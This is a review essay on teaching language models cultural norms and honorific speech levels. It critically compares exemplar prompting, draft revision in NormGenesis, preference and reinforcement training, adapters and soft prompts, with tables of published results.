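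For honorific speech levels, no published test seems to isolate the effect of adding worked examples to an otherwise identical instruction. *Analyzing Syntactic Generalization Capacity of Pre-trained Language Models on Japanese Honorific Conversion* (2023) came close. It tested GPT-3 models with an instruction to convert plain sentences into "the proper honorific sentence", and they scored below 25 per cent in every setting. The models mostly changed the verb ending *-suru* to the polite *-shimasu*, which shows courtesy to the listener, instead of using the forms that honour the people in the sentence.

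The researchers suspected the wording was the problem, because "honorific" can also cover ordinary polite forms. A few examples would have removed that ambiguity, and the researchers proposed trying them in future work. GPT-3 is now several generations old, so the result is little evidence of how current models behave, but the proposed comparison would still be useful.

### Exemplars in low-resource languages

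There is far more evidence on tasks unrelated to social norms. In *LLMs Are Few-Shot In-Context Low-Resource Language Learners*, Cahyawijaya, Lovenia and Fung (2024) tested two models with about 7 billion parameters on 25 low-resource languages from Africa, the Americas and South-East Asia. The models had to classify a text's sentiment or topic, or judge whether one sentence followed from another. Giving them three worked examples usually improved the results, and examples similar to the input worked better than random ones. English examples did about as well as examples in the language being tested.

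Translating the question into English and supplying English exemplars worked best, provided the translation was good. This method would not help with speech levels, because an English translation of a Javanese sentence loses the difference between ngoko and krama, and the answer would still have to be translated back into Javanese.

Another of their methods may be more promising for honorifics. The prompt included translated sentence pairs similar to the question, but no worked examples of the task. This improved results in 56 per cent of cases, typically by about 10 per cent, and lowered them by about 5 per cent in the rest. Pairs of ngoko and krama sentences could supply missing vocabulary in the same way, though nobody seems to have tried this for speech levels.

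Prathama, Purwarianti and Cahyawijaya (2025), in *Exploring The Effectiveness of In-Context Methods in Human-Aligned Large Language Models*, repeated much of this work with two newer chat models, Aya Expanse 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Their 20 languages included Korean, Javanese and Sundanese. Choosing examples similar to each input gave up to 31 per cent better results than using the same examples every time, but the tasks were again topic classification and reading comprehension.

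When a language has too few worked examples, a developer can borrow them from a related language. In *IndicGenBench* (2024), a set of tests for Indian languages, smaller models did nearly as well with Hindi examples as with examples in the test language. *PromptRefine* (Ghosal, Pal and colleagues, 2024) turned this idea into a method for languages such as Bodo, Santali and Manipuri, using examples from Hindi, Bengali and seven other better-resourced languages.

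Their program first selects better-resourced languages whose text vectors are close to those of the target language. For each language, it trains a retriever to pick exemplars. A language model scores each candidate by how probable the correct answer becomes when that candidate is in the prompt, and the retriever learns to rank the most helpful ones first. The program then averages the retrievers' weights into one retriever that can search every collection, and repeats the training and averaging for ten rounds. A final stage favours variety so that the 16 chosen exemplars aren't near-copies.

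The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B. Scores run from 0 to 100 and measure how much the model's output overlaps with a reference answer, in words for questions and in characters for the other tasks.

| Task | Language | No exemplars | Random | Most similar | PromptRefine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | Bodo | 1.2 | 5.8 | 5.1 | 17.3 |
| | Manipuri | 1.0 | 6.1 | 6.1 | 19.5 |
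| | Maithili | 13.1 | 18.7 | 18.0 | 25.6 |
| Translating into English | Santali | 16.8 | 16.9 | 18.7 | 23.6 |
| | Rajasthani | 37.9 | 37.7 | 38.3 | 45.9 |
| Summarising English text | Rajasthani | 1.1 | 8.4 | 11.0 | 15.9 |

PromptRefine clearly did best, while choosing examples by simple similarity was no better than choosing them at random for questions. The collections had to come from closely related languages, because those from random or unrelated languages helped little or not at all. The scores are still low, however. A score near 1 without examples also suggests that the model often misunderstood what kind of answer to give, so some of the gain may have come from showing it the format.

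None of these tasks scored register, even though Maithili, for example, marks respect in its verbs. Exemplars from other languages may help less with register. When Sarti and colleagues used them, BLOOM's accuracy on formality fell from 97.3 to 62.5 per cent, not far above the 50 per cent a model would get by always using the same register. Some of that fall may reflect translations into the wrong language. Still, a Spanish exemplar can show that the answer should be formal without showing which Hindi pronoun and verb form to use.

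### Prompted stories and stories by native writers

Hong and colleagues write that prompt-based methods often miss cultural and emotional nuance in low-resource languages, and they cite two studies. Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2024) didn't test cultural nuance and recommended that others do so. *Synthetic Data Generation for Culturally Nuanced Commonsense Reasoning in Low-Resource Languages* (Pranida, Genadi and Koto, 2025) reports results more favourable to prompting than the citation implies.

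Pranida and colleagues had six models from 2024 or earlier write very short stories in Javanese and Sundanese, each with one sensible ending and one wrong one. Every prompt included five examples and topics such as food, weddings or farming. For comparison, native speakers wrote stories on the same topics, and native speakers also corrected and adapted machine translations of Indonesian stories. Two native speakers of each language rated 50 stories from each source. Fluency is scored from 0 to 5, and the other columns give the percentage of stories that both raters accepted.

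| Source | Javanese: fluency | Javanese: correct | Javanese: culturally relevant | Sundanese: fluency | Sundanese: correct | Sundanese: culturally relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.5 | 96 | 68 | 4.2 | 80 | 96 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4.3 | 92 | 74 | 4.4 | 86 | 92 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.3 | 54 | 44 | 3.4 | 56 | 70 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2.1 | 0 | 6 | 1.5 | 0 | 4 |
| Corrected translation | 5.0 | 100 | 18 | 5.0 | 100 | 14 |
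| Native writers | 5.0 | 100 | 66 | 5.0 | 100 | 96 |

The two best models matched native writers on cultural relevance, within a margin of error of about 13 points for the Javanese figures. The models were less fluent and made more mistakes, especially in Sundanese. The native writers had an advantage on correctness because a second speaker had already removed stories with unclear endings. The same kind of prompt produced almost nothing usable from Mixtral, so the choice of model mattered a great deal.

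"Culturally relevant" here seems to refer mainly to content. A third of the native Javanese stories failed the criterion, presumably because they described events that could happen anywhere, not because their Javanese was unnatural. One sample story in the paper explains how people in Yogyakarta cook and eat *gudeg*, a dish of young jackfruit. It uses the ngoko verb *mangan* for "eat", which is normal in a story that isn't addressed to a particular person.

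The task therefore didn't require the models to choose a speech level for a listener. When the stories mentioned people respectfully, all six models repeatedly used *Pak* and *Bu*, the everyday Indonesian titles for men and women. A developer could use such prompts to collect plausible stories about Javanese food and weddings, but would probably get few examples of how a grandchild should speak to a grandmother.

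## An experiment in revising drafts against expert examples

Expert examples can also guide the revision of a first draft, a method called exemplar-guided refinement. Hong and colleagues used it to build *NormGenesis*, and they make the most direct published case that prompts alone are not enough to make models follow social norms in Korean and Chinese. The work won an award at EMNLP, a major conference on language processing, in November 2025.

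They wanted conversations that other people could use to train models, and produced 10,800, split equally between American English, Chinese and Korean. GPT-4.1's task was therefore to write scenes in which invented people spoke to one another correctly, or incorrectly on purpose, and it never had to address a user.

### From a norm to a conversation

The team worked in six steps:

1. They chose 12 categories of norm, such as apologies, requests and responses to compliments. A language model wrote ten specific norms per category for each language, and native speakers or cultural experts checked them.
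2. For each norm, GPT-4.1 wrote short scenarios and expanded each into a scene of three to five sentences. In a third of the scenes someone follows the norm, in a third someone breaks it, and in the rest someone breaks it and then makes amends.
3. An expert corrected one scene for each norm.
4. GPT-4.1 received that scene before and after correction, along with nine uncorrected ones, and rewrote the nine in the expert's style.
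5. A language model scored each new version and decided whether it needed another round.
6. GPT-4.1 turned each finished scene into a conversation of 5 to 15 turns and labelled every turn.

One of the Korean norms is to apologise to a superior immediately and without excuses. In a scene for this norm, an employee called Minsu presents the wrong figures at a meeting and has to answer to the company president.

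Scenes went through 1.2 rounds of revision on average. Each had at least one round, so at most a fifth had a second, and most of the revision happened in the first.

The expert corrected only the scenes. GPT-4.1 then wrote each conversation in a single pass, without an example, after being told to write natural, realistic dialogue that reflects the scene. This last step therefore still relied on prompting alone, though with a better scene in the prompt. GPT-4.1 also didn't always keep to the limit of 15 turns, and English conversations in which someone makes amends averaged 16.06.

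Hong and colleagues write that their system looks up suitable exemplars for each draft, but their appendix describes a simpler procedure in which each norm has one exemplar, used for all the other scenes about that norm. That exemplar still fits a scene better than a few fixed examples for all 120 norms would, but choosing it takes little searching.

### Mistakes in the first drafts

In one Korean draft, a man arrives late at a café where his friends are waiting. He says *yaedeura, jeongmal mianhaeyo* ("guys, I'm really sorry"), which combines a casual form of address with a verb in the polite haeyo speech level. His next sentence, *neohui da gidarige haetji?* ("I kept you all waiting, didn't I?"), is in hae, the level for close friends. Dropping the *-yo* from *mianhaeyo* would fix the mistake.

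In a Chinese draft, an employee finds a director cleaning the coffee machine and offers to take over. He calls the director *Lín gē* ("Brother Lin") and twice uses the respectful *nín*, but he switches to the familiar *nǐ* at the end, in *gē nǐ xiē huìr* ("have a rest, brother"). In another draft, a student apologising to a teacher for late homework begins in the style of classical written Chinese and ends with a breezy *bù hǎoyìsi ha* ("sorry about that").

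Some of the faults are unrelated to rank. In a Korean scene about a failed job interview, the son lowers his head and speaks three times, each time in the same words. A Chinese speaker tells his mother that he is "really really very very" sorry.

Hong and colleagues call such mistakes frequent but don't count them. This is a serious gap for honorifics, because a simple check of verb endings could have found many cases where friends use *-yo* to each other. The printed template for the first drafts requires realistic names and honorifics but doesn't give a speech level, so we can't tell from the drafts what GPT-4.1 would have written if the prompt had specified hae for these friends.

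The printed examples of revision are mixed on respect. In the first draft of the scene with the president, Minsu's apology is already in hapsyo, the right speech level. The revision changed the narrator's grammar instead. It replaced the plain *daedaphaetda* ("answered"), used of the president, with the respectful *malsseumhasyeotda*, and the plain *sajangnimege* ("to the president") with the respectful *sajangnimkke*.

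In a second scene about the same norm, the revision did the opposite and replaced the respectful *hasyeotda* ("said") with the plain *daphaetda* ("answered"). Either choice is acceptable, since Korean novels and news reports usually leave out honorifics for the people they describe. But the two changes don't follow a consistent rule.

One Chinese revision may even have made the scene less authentic. According to the team's own list of Chinese norms, people seldom bow when they apologise in everyday life. The first draft of the scene describes a late employee apologising without bowing, but in the revised version he bows slightly. The latecomer in the other revised Chinese scene with an apology also bows slightly.

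It isn't clear whether an expert or GPT-4.1 added the bows. They may have come from how the team compiled the norms. The team had a model derive the Korean norms from South Koreans' answers to the World Values Survey, then adapt existing Chinese and English norms to match the Korean ones. But they told the model to reflect the target culture rather than translate literally, and native speakers checked the results.

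### Scores before and after revision

The team rated the scenes from 1 to 5 on how well they fitted the norm and on language quality. The published figures are averages of GPT-4o's and human ratings.

| | First draft | After revision | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean, fit with the norm | 4.577 | 4.908 | 0.331 |
| Korean, language quality | 3.589 | 4.910 | 1.321 |
| Chinese, fit with the norm | 4.855 | 4.995 | 0.140 |
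| Chinese, language quality | 3.603 | 4.926 | 1.323 |

The revised scenes also scored 4.766 in Korean and 4.865 in Chinese for keeping the original meaning.

GPT-4.1's first drafts scored about 4.6 and 4.9 out of 5 for fit, which suggests that the prompts had conveyed the norms. The characters mostly did what the norm required, but the prose was clumsy. Revision improved language quality four times as much as fit in Korean, and more than nine times as much in Chinese.

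Two Chinese conversations, one from an unrevised scene and one from its revised version, show the difference. In the first, a latecomer tells the director *nín shuō de zhèngquè*, a stiff phrase meaning "what you say is correct". In the second, he says *nín shuō de duì*, the ordinary way to say "you're right". He uses the respectful *nín* in both.

Revision may have done more than polish the language, for two reasons. First, the fit scores were already near perfect, and revision closed 78 per cent of the remaining gap in Korean and 97 per cent in Chinese. Second, the judge of fit was instructed to ignore grammar and style, so a stray *-yo* between friends would lower the language score, if it lowered either. Some of the gain in language quality may therefore come from better honorifics, but it is impossible to tell how much from the published scores.

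The team also ran a small pilot in Malay and Urdu to see whether the method works outside East Asia. These scores are averages across all the criteria.

| | First draft | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| Malay, rated by GPT-4o | 3.623 | 4.830 |
| Malay, rated by people | 2.666 | 4.333 |
| Urdu, rated by GPT-4o | 3.217 | 4.777 |
| Urdu, rated by people | 3.166 | 4.222 |

People and GPT-4o both preferred the revised scenes, though GPT-4o gave higher scores throughout. The team published only a combined score, so the pilot doesn't show whether revision improved the scenes' handling of norms or their language. The revised averages also appear to include a score for keeping the original meaning, a score that first drafts can't have.

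### Problems with the scoring

GPT-4o rated the two versions of a scene side by side, and the scoring prompt labelled them "Initial Text" and "Refined Text". A judge who knows which text is supposed to be better tends to score it higher. Researchers usually avoid this by hiding the labels and varying the order. *LoCar* also found that LLM judges are unreliable on Korean speech levels, so GPT-4o may have missed some of the errors that motivated the project.

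The experiment used the same scoring method to decide when to stop revising. Scenes that scored badly got another round, and the published averages cover only the final versions. This may have inflated the results, but only slightly, since few scenes had a second round.

Hong and colleagues acknowledge that judgments about social norms are subjective. As precautions, they wrote detailed scoring guides, had several experts review one another's work, and recruited six native speakers from outside the team, all graduate students (four Korean and two Chinese). Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (0 for chance level, 1 for complete agreement), was 0.81 among the Korean raters and 0.72 between the Chinese raters. That is respectable, but graduate students may not share a senior manager's sense of how an employee should apologise to a president.

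The number of human ratings is also in doubt. The team says it sampled 100 conversations of each type for the raters. Yet all 36 human averages for the Korean and Chinese conversations are multiples of one eighth (4.625 or 3.125, for example), as averages of eight ratings would be. Averages of several hundred ratings would almost never all fall on eighths. The human scores for Malay and Urdu are consistent with as few as three ratings per criterion.

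Hong and colleagues compared people's scores for the finished conversations with GPT-4o's and found correlations of 0.93 in Korean and 0.95 in Chinese. Much of that agreement comes from the conversations in which someone breaks a norm on purpose, which both people and GPT-4o marked down. Without those conversations, the correlation between the published Korean averages falls to about 0.4. GPT-4o gave the norm-following Korean conversations an average of 5.000 for naturalness, finding almost nothing wrong with any of them, while people gave them an average of 4.25.

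### The missing comparison

Hong and colleagues attribute the improvement to the exemplars, but the revision step differs from the first draft in at least three ways: GPT-4.1 gets a second attempt, a corrected example and new instructions. The instructions are to make the scene culturally rich, to avoid shortening the text and to avoid repetition, one of the known faults in the drafts.

The experiment didn't test GPT-4.1 revising its drafts without an exemplar, or seeing the exemplar before writing the first draft. A plain request to improve the Korean might have achieved most of the gain, or very little of it. The results show that one pass with a short prompt did worse than two passes with an exemplar and a longer prompt. They don't show a general limit of prompting, because the second pass is also prompting.

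*NormGenesis* also relies on earlier datasets as evidence against prompt-based methods, and describes them as using fixed prompts with few cues about norms. The closest is *NormDial*, for which Li, Subramanian and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT write 4,231 conversations in Chinese and English. Ten of the twelve norm categories in *NormGenesis* come from *NormDial*.

The description is not quite fair. Li and colleagues gave ChatGPT a specific norm that native speakers had checked, had it write a scenario and then a fuller situation, and used few-shot prompting for the conversation by including a worked example. Their dataset also contains no Korean, so the faulty Korean conversation that Hong and colleagues attribute to this earlier method must be their own reconstruction.

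*NormDial* offers some support for their view of Chinese. Raters scored its conversations from 1 to 5, along with 20 conversations per language that native speakers had written for the same kinds of scene.

| | Chinese, ChatGPT | Chinese, people | English, ChatGPT | English, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 3.78 | 4.50 | 4.41 | 4.15 |
| Sounds like a native speaker | 3.78 | 4.60 | 4.78 | 4.95 |
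| Coherent | 3.94 | 4.55 | 4.85 | 4.20 |
| Interesting | 3.66 | 4.25 | 4.22 | 3.95 |

ChatGPT scored lower than people on every measure in Chinese but higher on three of the four in English. Raters nevertheless judged 92.5 per cent of its Chinese conversations to be about the right norm, against 86.5 per cent of its English ones. The weakness in Chinese was in the wording more than in the choice of norm, as with the first drafts in *NormGenesis*.

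Ratings of naturalness seem to reward tidy writing, however. Transcripts of Chinese conversations from online videos scored only 3.69, slightly below ChatGPT.

### Preference tests on trained models

The other main evidence in *NormGenesis* comes from models trained on the finished conversations. Native speakers chose between replies from a fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini and those from other versions, without knowing which was which. The table gives the percentage of cases in which they preferred each version.

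| Language | Trained on *NormGenesis* | Trained on *NormDial* | Not trained further |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 68 | – | 32 |
| Chinese | 77 | 18 | 5 |

If each row represents about 100 comparisons, the margin of error is around nine points, so chance can't explain either result. Hong and colleagues note that some raters preferred the untrained model's short, direct replies when a situation called for a quick apology.

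These tests compare sets of training data, not ways of prompting. No version of GPT-4o-mini received a better instruction, an example or a chance to revise its reply. The team also did not train a version on the unrevised drafts, which would have shown how much the revision contributed.

The comparison with *NormDial* also involves models of different ages. ChatGPT wrote the *NormDial* conversations in 2023, while GPT-4.1 wrote those in the other dataset in 2025. Two years of progress in language models could account for much of the preference, particularly in Chinese, where the older model was weak.

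Tests with an LLM judge fit this explanation. Across three models, the judge preferred the version trained on *NormGenesis* to the one trained on *NormDial* in 71 to 79 per cent of Chinese cases but only 51 to 65 per cent of English ones. The pattern also fits the team's view that revision matters most outside English, and the results don't show which explanation is right.

In another test, two versions of GPT-4o-mini, one trained on *NormGenesis* and the other on *NormDial*, continued 100 conversations that began with someone breaking a norm. Raters preferred the *NormGenesis* version 82 per cent of the time. Its training data included conversations in which people make amends, while the *NormDial* version's data showed people only keeping or breaking norms, so the result mostly shows that such examples help a model learn to repair a conversation.

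Hong and colleagues also counted the sequences of steps that speakers in their conversations used to make amends. The most common sequence in English was an explanation, then an apology, then an offer to put things right. In Chinese, the apology came before the explanation. In Korean, speakers most often began with empathy, then apologised and explained. Each sequence appeared in only about a third of the conversations in its language. The team sees cultural differences in these patterns, but GPT-4.1 wrote the conversations, so the patterns may reflect how the model portrays each culture as much as how people behave.

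### Rewriting remarks that break a norm

Two projects from 2024 come closer to testing revision in isolation. Both study people's remarks rather than a model's own drafts, and both use Chinese norms.

For *RENOVI*, Zhan, Li and colleagues (2024) collected 512 Chinese conversations that people had written to show someone keeping or breaking a social norm. They had ChatGPT rewrite 100 of the remarks that broke a norm, giving it the conversation and the relevant rules but no examples. Six raters then judged ChatGPT's rewrites, mixed in with rewrites by people.

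| | People | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| The new version resolves the violation | 96% | 87% |
| The explanation identifies what was wrong | 95% | 90% |
| The explanation shows why the new version works | 88% | 82% |

An instruction without examples was therefore enough for a 2023 model to repair most violations in Chinese. Hong and colleagues cite *RENOVI* among the prompt-based methods whose limits motivated their own, but this result suggests that prompting can work. ChatGPT's versions were nearly 50% longer than those people wrote, which suggests some of the wordiness that Hong and colleagues criticize.

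The task was easier than revising a draft in one respect, because the prompt identified both the faulty remark and the rule. It also did not require choosing a speech level, whereas the same task in Korean would.

*SADAS* (Hua, Li and colleagues, 2024) used examples for the same purpose in live conversation. The system helps an English speaker and a Mandarin speaker talk when neither knows the other's language. The English speaker wears a headset that can display text. The system transcribes and translates each remark, checks whether the remark breaks a norm, and if so has GPT-3.5 rewrite it. The rewriting prompt contains ten human-written pairs of faulty and corrected remarks.

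If the violation is minor, the listener hears the corrected version automatically. If it could damage the relationship, the headset shows the speaker both versions with an explanation, and the speaker chooses which to send.

*SADAS* intercepts a remark before the listener hears it, so from the listener's side it doesn't repair violations only after they happen, as Hong and colleagues describe. Its sequence of draft, exemplars and rewrite is much like the one in their *NormGenesis*. The main difference is that *SADAS* uses the same ten exemplar pairs for every violation, while *NormGenesis* has an exemplar for each norm.

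Neither project compares rewriting with and without exemplars. ChatGPT's 87 per cent in *RENOVI* can't be compared with the *SADAS* system's results to show what the ten pairs added, because the remarks and measures differ. There seems to be no published repeat of the *NormGenesis* experiment, and no test of whether a model can correct its own honorifics in Korean, Javanese or a similar language without an exemplar.

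Such self-revision would also depend on the model noticing its mistakes. Li and colleagues gave ChatGPT a norm and a Chinese conversation and asked which turns broke the norm. It found 86 per cent of the violations, but only 54 per cent of the turns it flagged were actual violations. Many of the false alarms were remarks that led up to one.

ChatGPT did worse in the tests by Hua and colleagues, who gave it labelled examples but apparently not the specific rule for each conversation. It found 47 per cent of the violations, and 36 per cent of those it flagged were real. A model with similar error rates would miss many faulty sentences and rewrite many good ones. Both tests used models from 2023 or earlier, so a current model may well do better, but a developer who wants a model to check its own Korean should first measure how many wrong verb endings it finds.

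## Studies that train the norm into the model

Preference training worked better than examples in the prompt for taarof, but the tests of models trained on *NormGenesis* conversations did not compare them with an improved prompt. Several other studies directly compare training with prompting.

### Rewards based on survey answers

In *CultureRL*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5 3B, a small model, for Argentina, Bangladesh, Brazil, China, Germany, Iraq, South Korea, Turkey and the United States. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, receives a score for each and becomes more likely to write answers like the high-scoring ones.

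Their norms come from the World Values Survey. They kept 62 questions on which countries' most common answers differ, sorted them into eight groups such as religion and gender roles, and turned each country's most common answer into a sentence. One of the Turkish norms puts work before spare time. Training then repeats five steps:

1. A program takes a training question and finds the group of norms closest to it in meaning. If no group is close enough, it discards the question.
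2. The model writes several answers.
3. GPT-4o-mini compares each answer with the country's norms in that group. An answer earns 1 if it supports a norm, −1 if it contradicts any, and 0 if it is unrelated or evasive.
4. The program compares each reward with those of the other answers to the same question.
5. Training adjusts the weights to make the better answers more probable, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

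The comparison in the fourth step is:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If four answers receive rewards of 1, 0, 0 and −1, the average is 0 and the standard deviation is about 0.71, so the first answer's advantage is about 1.4 and the last answer's is about −1.4. If all four receive the same reward, the model learns nothing from the question.

The method needs about 500 questions per country but no model answers, so it is attractive where good examples are scarce. The prompting method, SelfAlignment, adds survey statements to the prompt as examples, choosing ones similar to the question. The table averages the nine countries' scores. Its last column is an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, for recognising offensive and other harmful content in nine languages.

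| Method | Match with World Values Survey (higher is better) | Distance on Hofstede's survey (lower is better) | Content moderation (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 72.5 | 246 | 41.2 |
| Exemplars in the prompt | 75.1 | 269 | 31.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, one model per country | 75.9 | 164 | 42.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, one model for all | 79.5 | 135 | 42.1 |
| CultureRL, one model per country | 79.5 | 120 | 48.3 |
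| CultureRL, one model for all | 82.8 | 118 | 48.2 |

On the World Values Survey, the best version of CultureRL beat prompting by 7.7 points and the best supervised fine-tuning by 3.3. Prompting did worse than no intervention on the other two tests, perhaps because statements about religion or work in the prompt make it harder for a small model to detect insults. They might not affect a larger model in this way.

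Zhao and colleagues report the biggest gains on the World Values Survey in low-resource regions. Their averages for that group match the averages for Argentina, Bangladesh, Iraq and Turkey, so the group includes a Spanish-speaking country. They give no prompting figures for the groups, but these can be calculated from the country scores. With one model per country, CultureRL led prompting by 6.5 points in the low-resource group and 2.9 in the other group. With one model for all nine countries, it led by 7.7 points in both. The low-resource advantage therefore depends on the training set-up, and much of it comes from an 11-point lead in Iraq.

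The norms used for the rewards also came from the World Values Survey, so a good score on it partly shows that the model learned what it was rewarded for. Hofstede's questionnaire and the moderation tests are more independent of the rewards, and CultureRL did well on both.

The researchers also had GPT-4o compare free-text answers to 100 questions on values. It preferred CultureRL to supervised fine-tuning in most countries, but it was given the survey statements when judging, and the test didn't compare either method with prompting. In one example, the trained model says that a person who has cut off their family should still pay for the family's care, because Iraqis value family. The other model discusses the dilemma without taking a side. The first answer matches the majority view more closely, but an Iraqi user who wants advice might prefer the second.

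### An adapter for each culture

Many researchers avoid retraining a whole model by adding an adapter, a small set of new numbers that training can change while the original weights stay fixed. In the common method called LoRA, the adapter for a table of weights W consists of two thin tables, B and A:

adapted weights = W + B × A

A table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights has about 16.8 million numbers. If B and A are 64 numbers wide, the adapter has about 0.5 million. A developer can store one adapter per culture and load the one that fits the user.

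*From Surveys to Narratives* (Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared such adapters with a prompt that tells the model it is a chatbot from a given country and understands its culture. The task was to decide whether a text is offensive by that country's norms, in ten languages including Arabic, Bengali and Korean. The researchers trained the first adapters on answers to the World Values Survey.

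For Llama 3.1 8B before assistant training, the adapters raised the average F1 score from 23.8 to 27.2. For the assistant version, which developers would normally use, they lowered it from 30.3 to 28.0, and more than half of the drop came from Spanish. (The paper reports 30.0 for the prompt, but its ten scores average 30.3.) The adapters averaged 29.6 over three training runs, so they probably did about as well as the prompt.

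Even the gain in the first model may have little to do with culture. Its share of unusable answers, such as nonsense or replies that ignored the question, fell from 20 to 15 per cent. Adilazuarda and colleagues conclude that training on the survey mainly taught the model to follow instructions.

They also found interference between cultures. An adapter that captures something specifically Korean should score higher on the Korean test than the Turkish or Greek adapter. Their measure of distinctiveness divides each adapter's score on its own culture by the best score any adapter got on that culture, then averages these ratios, so a perfect result is 1. If the Korean adapter scores 30 on Korean texts and the Turkish adapter has the best score, 40, the Korean ratio is 0.75.

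| Llama 3.1 8B, assistant version | Offensiveness (F1) | Distinctiveness | General knowledge (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country named in the prompt | 30.3 | – | 45.4 |
| Adapter: survey | 29.6 | 0.76 | 42.8 |
| Adapter: *NormAd* stories | 38.4 | 0.85 | 19.6 |
| Adapter: survey and *NormAd* | 40.9 | 0.89 | 50.4 |
| Adapter: survey, *NormAd* and Wikipedia | 38.2 | 0.76 | 52.6 |

Adding the etiquette stories from *NormAd* made a large difference overall, though it barely changed the scores of Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B. The stories show someone acting on a norm in a particular situation, whereas a survey answer gives only an attitude. Adapters trained on both kinds of data beat the prompt by more than ten points. But the prompt named a country without describing any norms, so the comparison mixes the effect of training with the effect of having the stories. Nobody tested a prompt that included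 relevant stories.

*CoCoA* (2026) offers clearer evidence that naming the culture in a prompt does little to reduce bias. It measured cultural bias in sentence completion across ten language settings. Telling Llama 3.1 8B that it had a given cultural background changed its bias score from 36.4 to 36.2. When the prompt also included a request to think about how that culture differs from Western ones, the score was 36.9. Trained adapters lowered it to 15.2. For Qwen3 8B, neither prompt brought the score below 41, while training reduced it to 24.9. But neither prompt stated what the model should do differently, so the study doesn't show how training compares with a specific instruction.

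### Preferences of native speakers

In *CARE*, Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025) had native speakers of Chinese, Arabic and Japanese rate nine models' answers to questions about the speakers' own and other cultures, including social norms. The researchers paired the best and worst answers to each question and used the pairs to train four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters by direct preference optimization, the method that worked best for taarof. They also tried a role-play prompt.

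The table shows the four models' average scores, on a scale of 1 to 10, for free-text answers in the local language to 150 new questions per culture. The last column shows scores for the much larger DeepSeek V3 with a plain prompt.

| Culture | Plain prompt | Role-play prompt | Preference training | Training and role-play | DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arab | 3.84 | 3.75 | 4.29 | 4.33 | 8.04 |
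| Chinese | 5.27 | 5.49 | 5.75 | 5.81 | 9.16 |
| Japanese | 3.46 | 3.54 | 3.68 | 3.74 | 8.45 |

Training helped more than role-play on average, but role-play alone beat training in 3 of the 12 combinations of model and culture. For Qwen2.5 7B in Chinese, role-play raised the score from 7.29 to 7.94, while training raised it to 7.61. A prompt asking the model to reason step by step also beat training in three combinations, including Qwen in Chinese, so at least one of the two prompts beat training in 5 of the 12. This count slightly favors prompting because it uses the better prompt for each combination, chosen after the results are known.

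Both effects are much smaller than the difference between models. A developer who can afford DeepSeek V3 gains about four points by switching to it, compared with half a point or less from training a small model.

Models that started out weak also improved little. Mistral 7B scored 2.34 in Japanese before preference training and 2.35 after it. Guo and colleagues infer that a model needs some cultural knowledge before preference training can help, and another of their tests supports this. Llama 3.1 8B scored 2.63 on the Japanese questions, while a version trained further on Japanese text scored 5.69. Preference training then added only 0.32 to that version's score. At least for Japanese, training on more text in the language helped far more than training on ratings of answers, but Javanese krama lacks the plentiful text that Japanese has.

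GPT-4o scored these answers, and its scores correlated at 0.93 with those of native speakers. That correlation is for cultural questions in general, so it doesn't show that GPT-4o detects a wrong honorific.

### Prompts made of numbers

Soft prompt tuning lies between prompting and training. A language model first converts each token of a prompt into a list of numbers called an embedding. A soft prompt is a set of such lists that need not correspond to any words:

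input = [v₁, v₂, …, v₁₀, embeddings of the user's text]

Training adjusts the "virtual tokens" v₁ to v₁₀ and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Prompt-tuning adds these tokens only at the start of the input, while prefix-tuning adds trained numbers at every layer. For both methods, the developer needs access to the model's internals, because a service that accepts only text can't take the trained numbers as input.

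Masoud, Ferianc and colleagues (2025), in *Cultural Alignment in Large Language Models Using Soft Prompt Tuning*, used an evolutionary search to learn ten virtual tokens for each of Saudi Arabia, the United States, China and India. Ordinary training doesn't work here because it needs a signal for each answer, and a model's position on Hofstede's six scales is known only after it has answered the whole questionnaire. In each round, the model completes the survey with each of seven candidate prompts, and the program scores each prompt by the average distance between the model's results and the country's real values. It then makes new candidates by moving the existing ones towards the best and adding differences between others, for up to 50 rounds.

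The search brought models closer to the target in 15 of 16 combinations of model and country. The World Values Survey is a better test, because the search optimized closeness to the target and never used the survey. On the survey, handwritten exemplars gave a lower error than the soft prompts in 9 of 16 cases, including all four for Saudi Arabia, but the soft prompts ranked countries more accurately.

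A survey score can be misleading. One trial run for China matched Hofstede's figures best of all 15 settings tried, but it scored only 10 out of 100 when language models compared its written replies with the untuned model's. A score of 50 would mean no preference, and most other settings scored between 65 and 80. The search had evidently found numbers that produced the right survey answers but poor replies.

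In a 2026 French conference paper, *Affinage efficace des paramètres pour l'adaptation des grands modèles de langues*, Le Bellier tested both kinds of soft prompt on everyday knowledge, such as what preschool children eat as a snack. The model, OLMo 7B, answered multiple-choice questions in English that named the country. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Method | Spain | Mexico | China | South Korea | Iran | Algeria |
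|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country named in the question | 74.2 | 72.4 | 68.1 | 66.2 | 62.0 | 55.1 |
| Prompt-tuning | 80.6 | 80.6 | 81.4 | 76.0 | 74.8 | 72.6 |
| Prefix-tuning | 82.0 | 79.7 | 81.4 | 76.2 | 78.6 | 74.1 |

The gains were largest for Algeria and Iran, where the model started lowest. Prefix-tuning trained about a thousand times as many parameters as prompt-tuning but did only slightly better. Results for the same country typically varied by three to seven points between runs.

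Some of the improvement may come from how the test is built. The wrong options are other countries' answers to the same question, so a model tuned on Algeria can learn to pick the option that looks most Algerian while making little use of the question. Some may also come from learning the answer format. Le Bellier checked this by training on questions with the country removed, and accuracy fell below that of the untuned model. But many of those questions had no knowable answer without a country, so the training may have taught the model to guess.

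### Answers on a form and replies to a person

Most of these tests do not involve conversation, and none of the results covers an exchange of several turns.

| Study | Main test | Free-text replies |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Surveys and labelling of texts | Yes, but compared only with supervised fine-tuning |
| Adilazuarda and colleagues | Labelling texts as offensive | No |
| *CoCoA* | Sentence completion | No |
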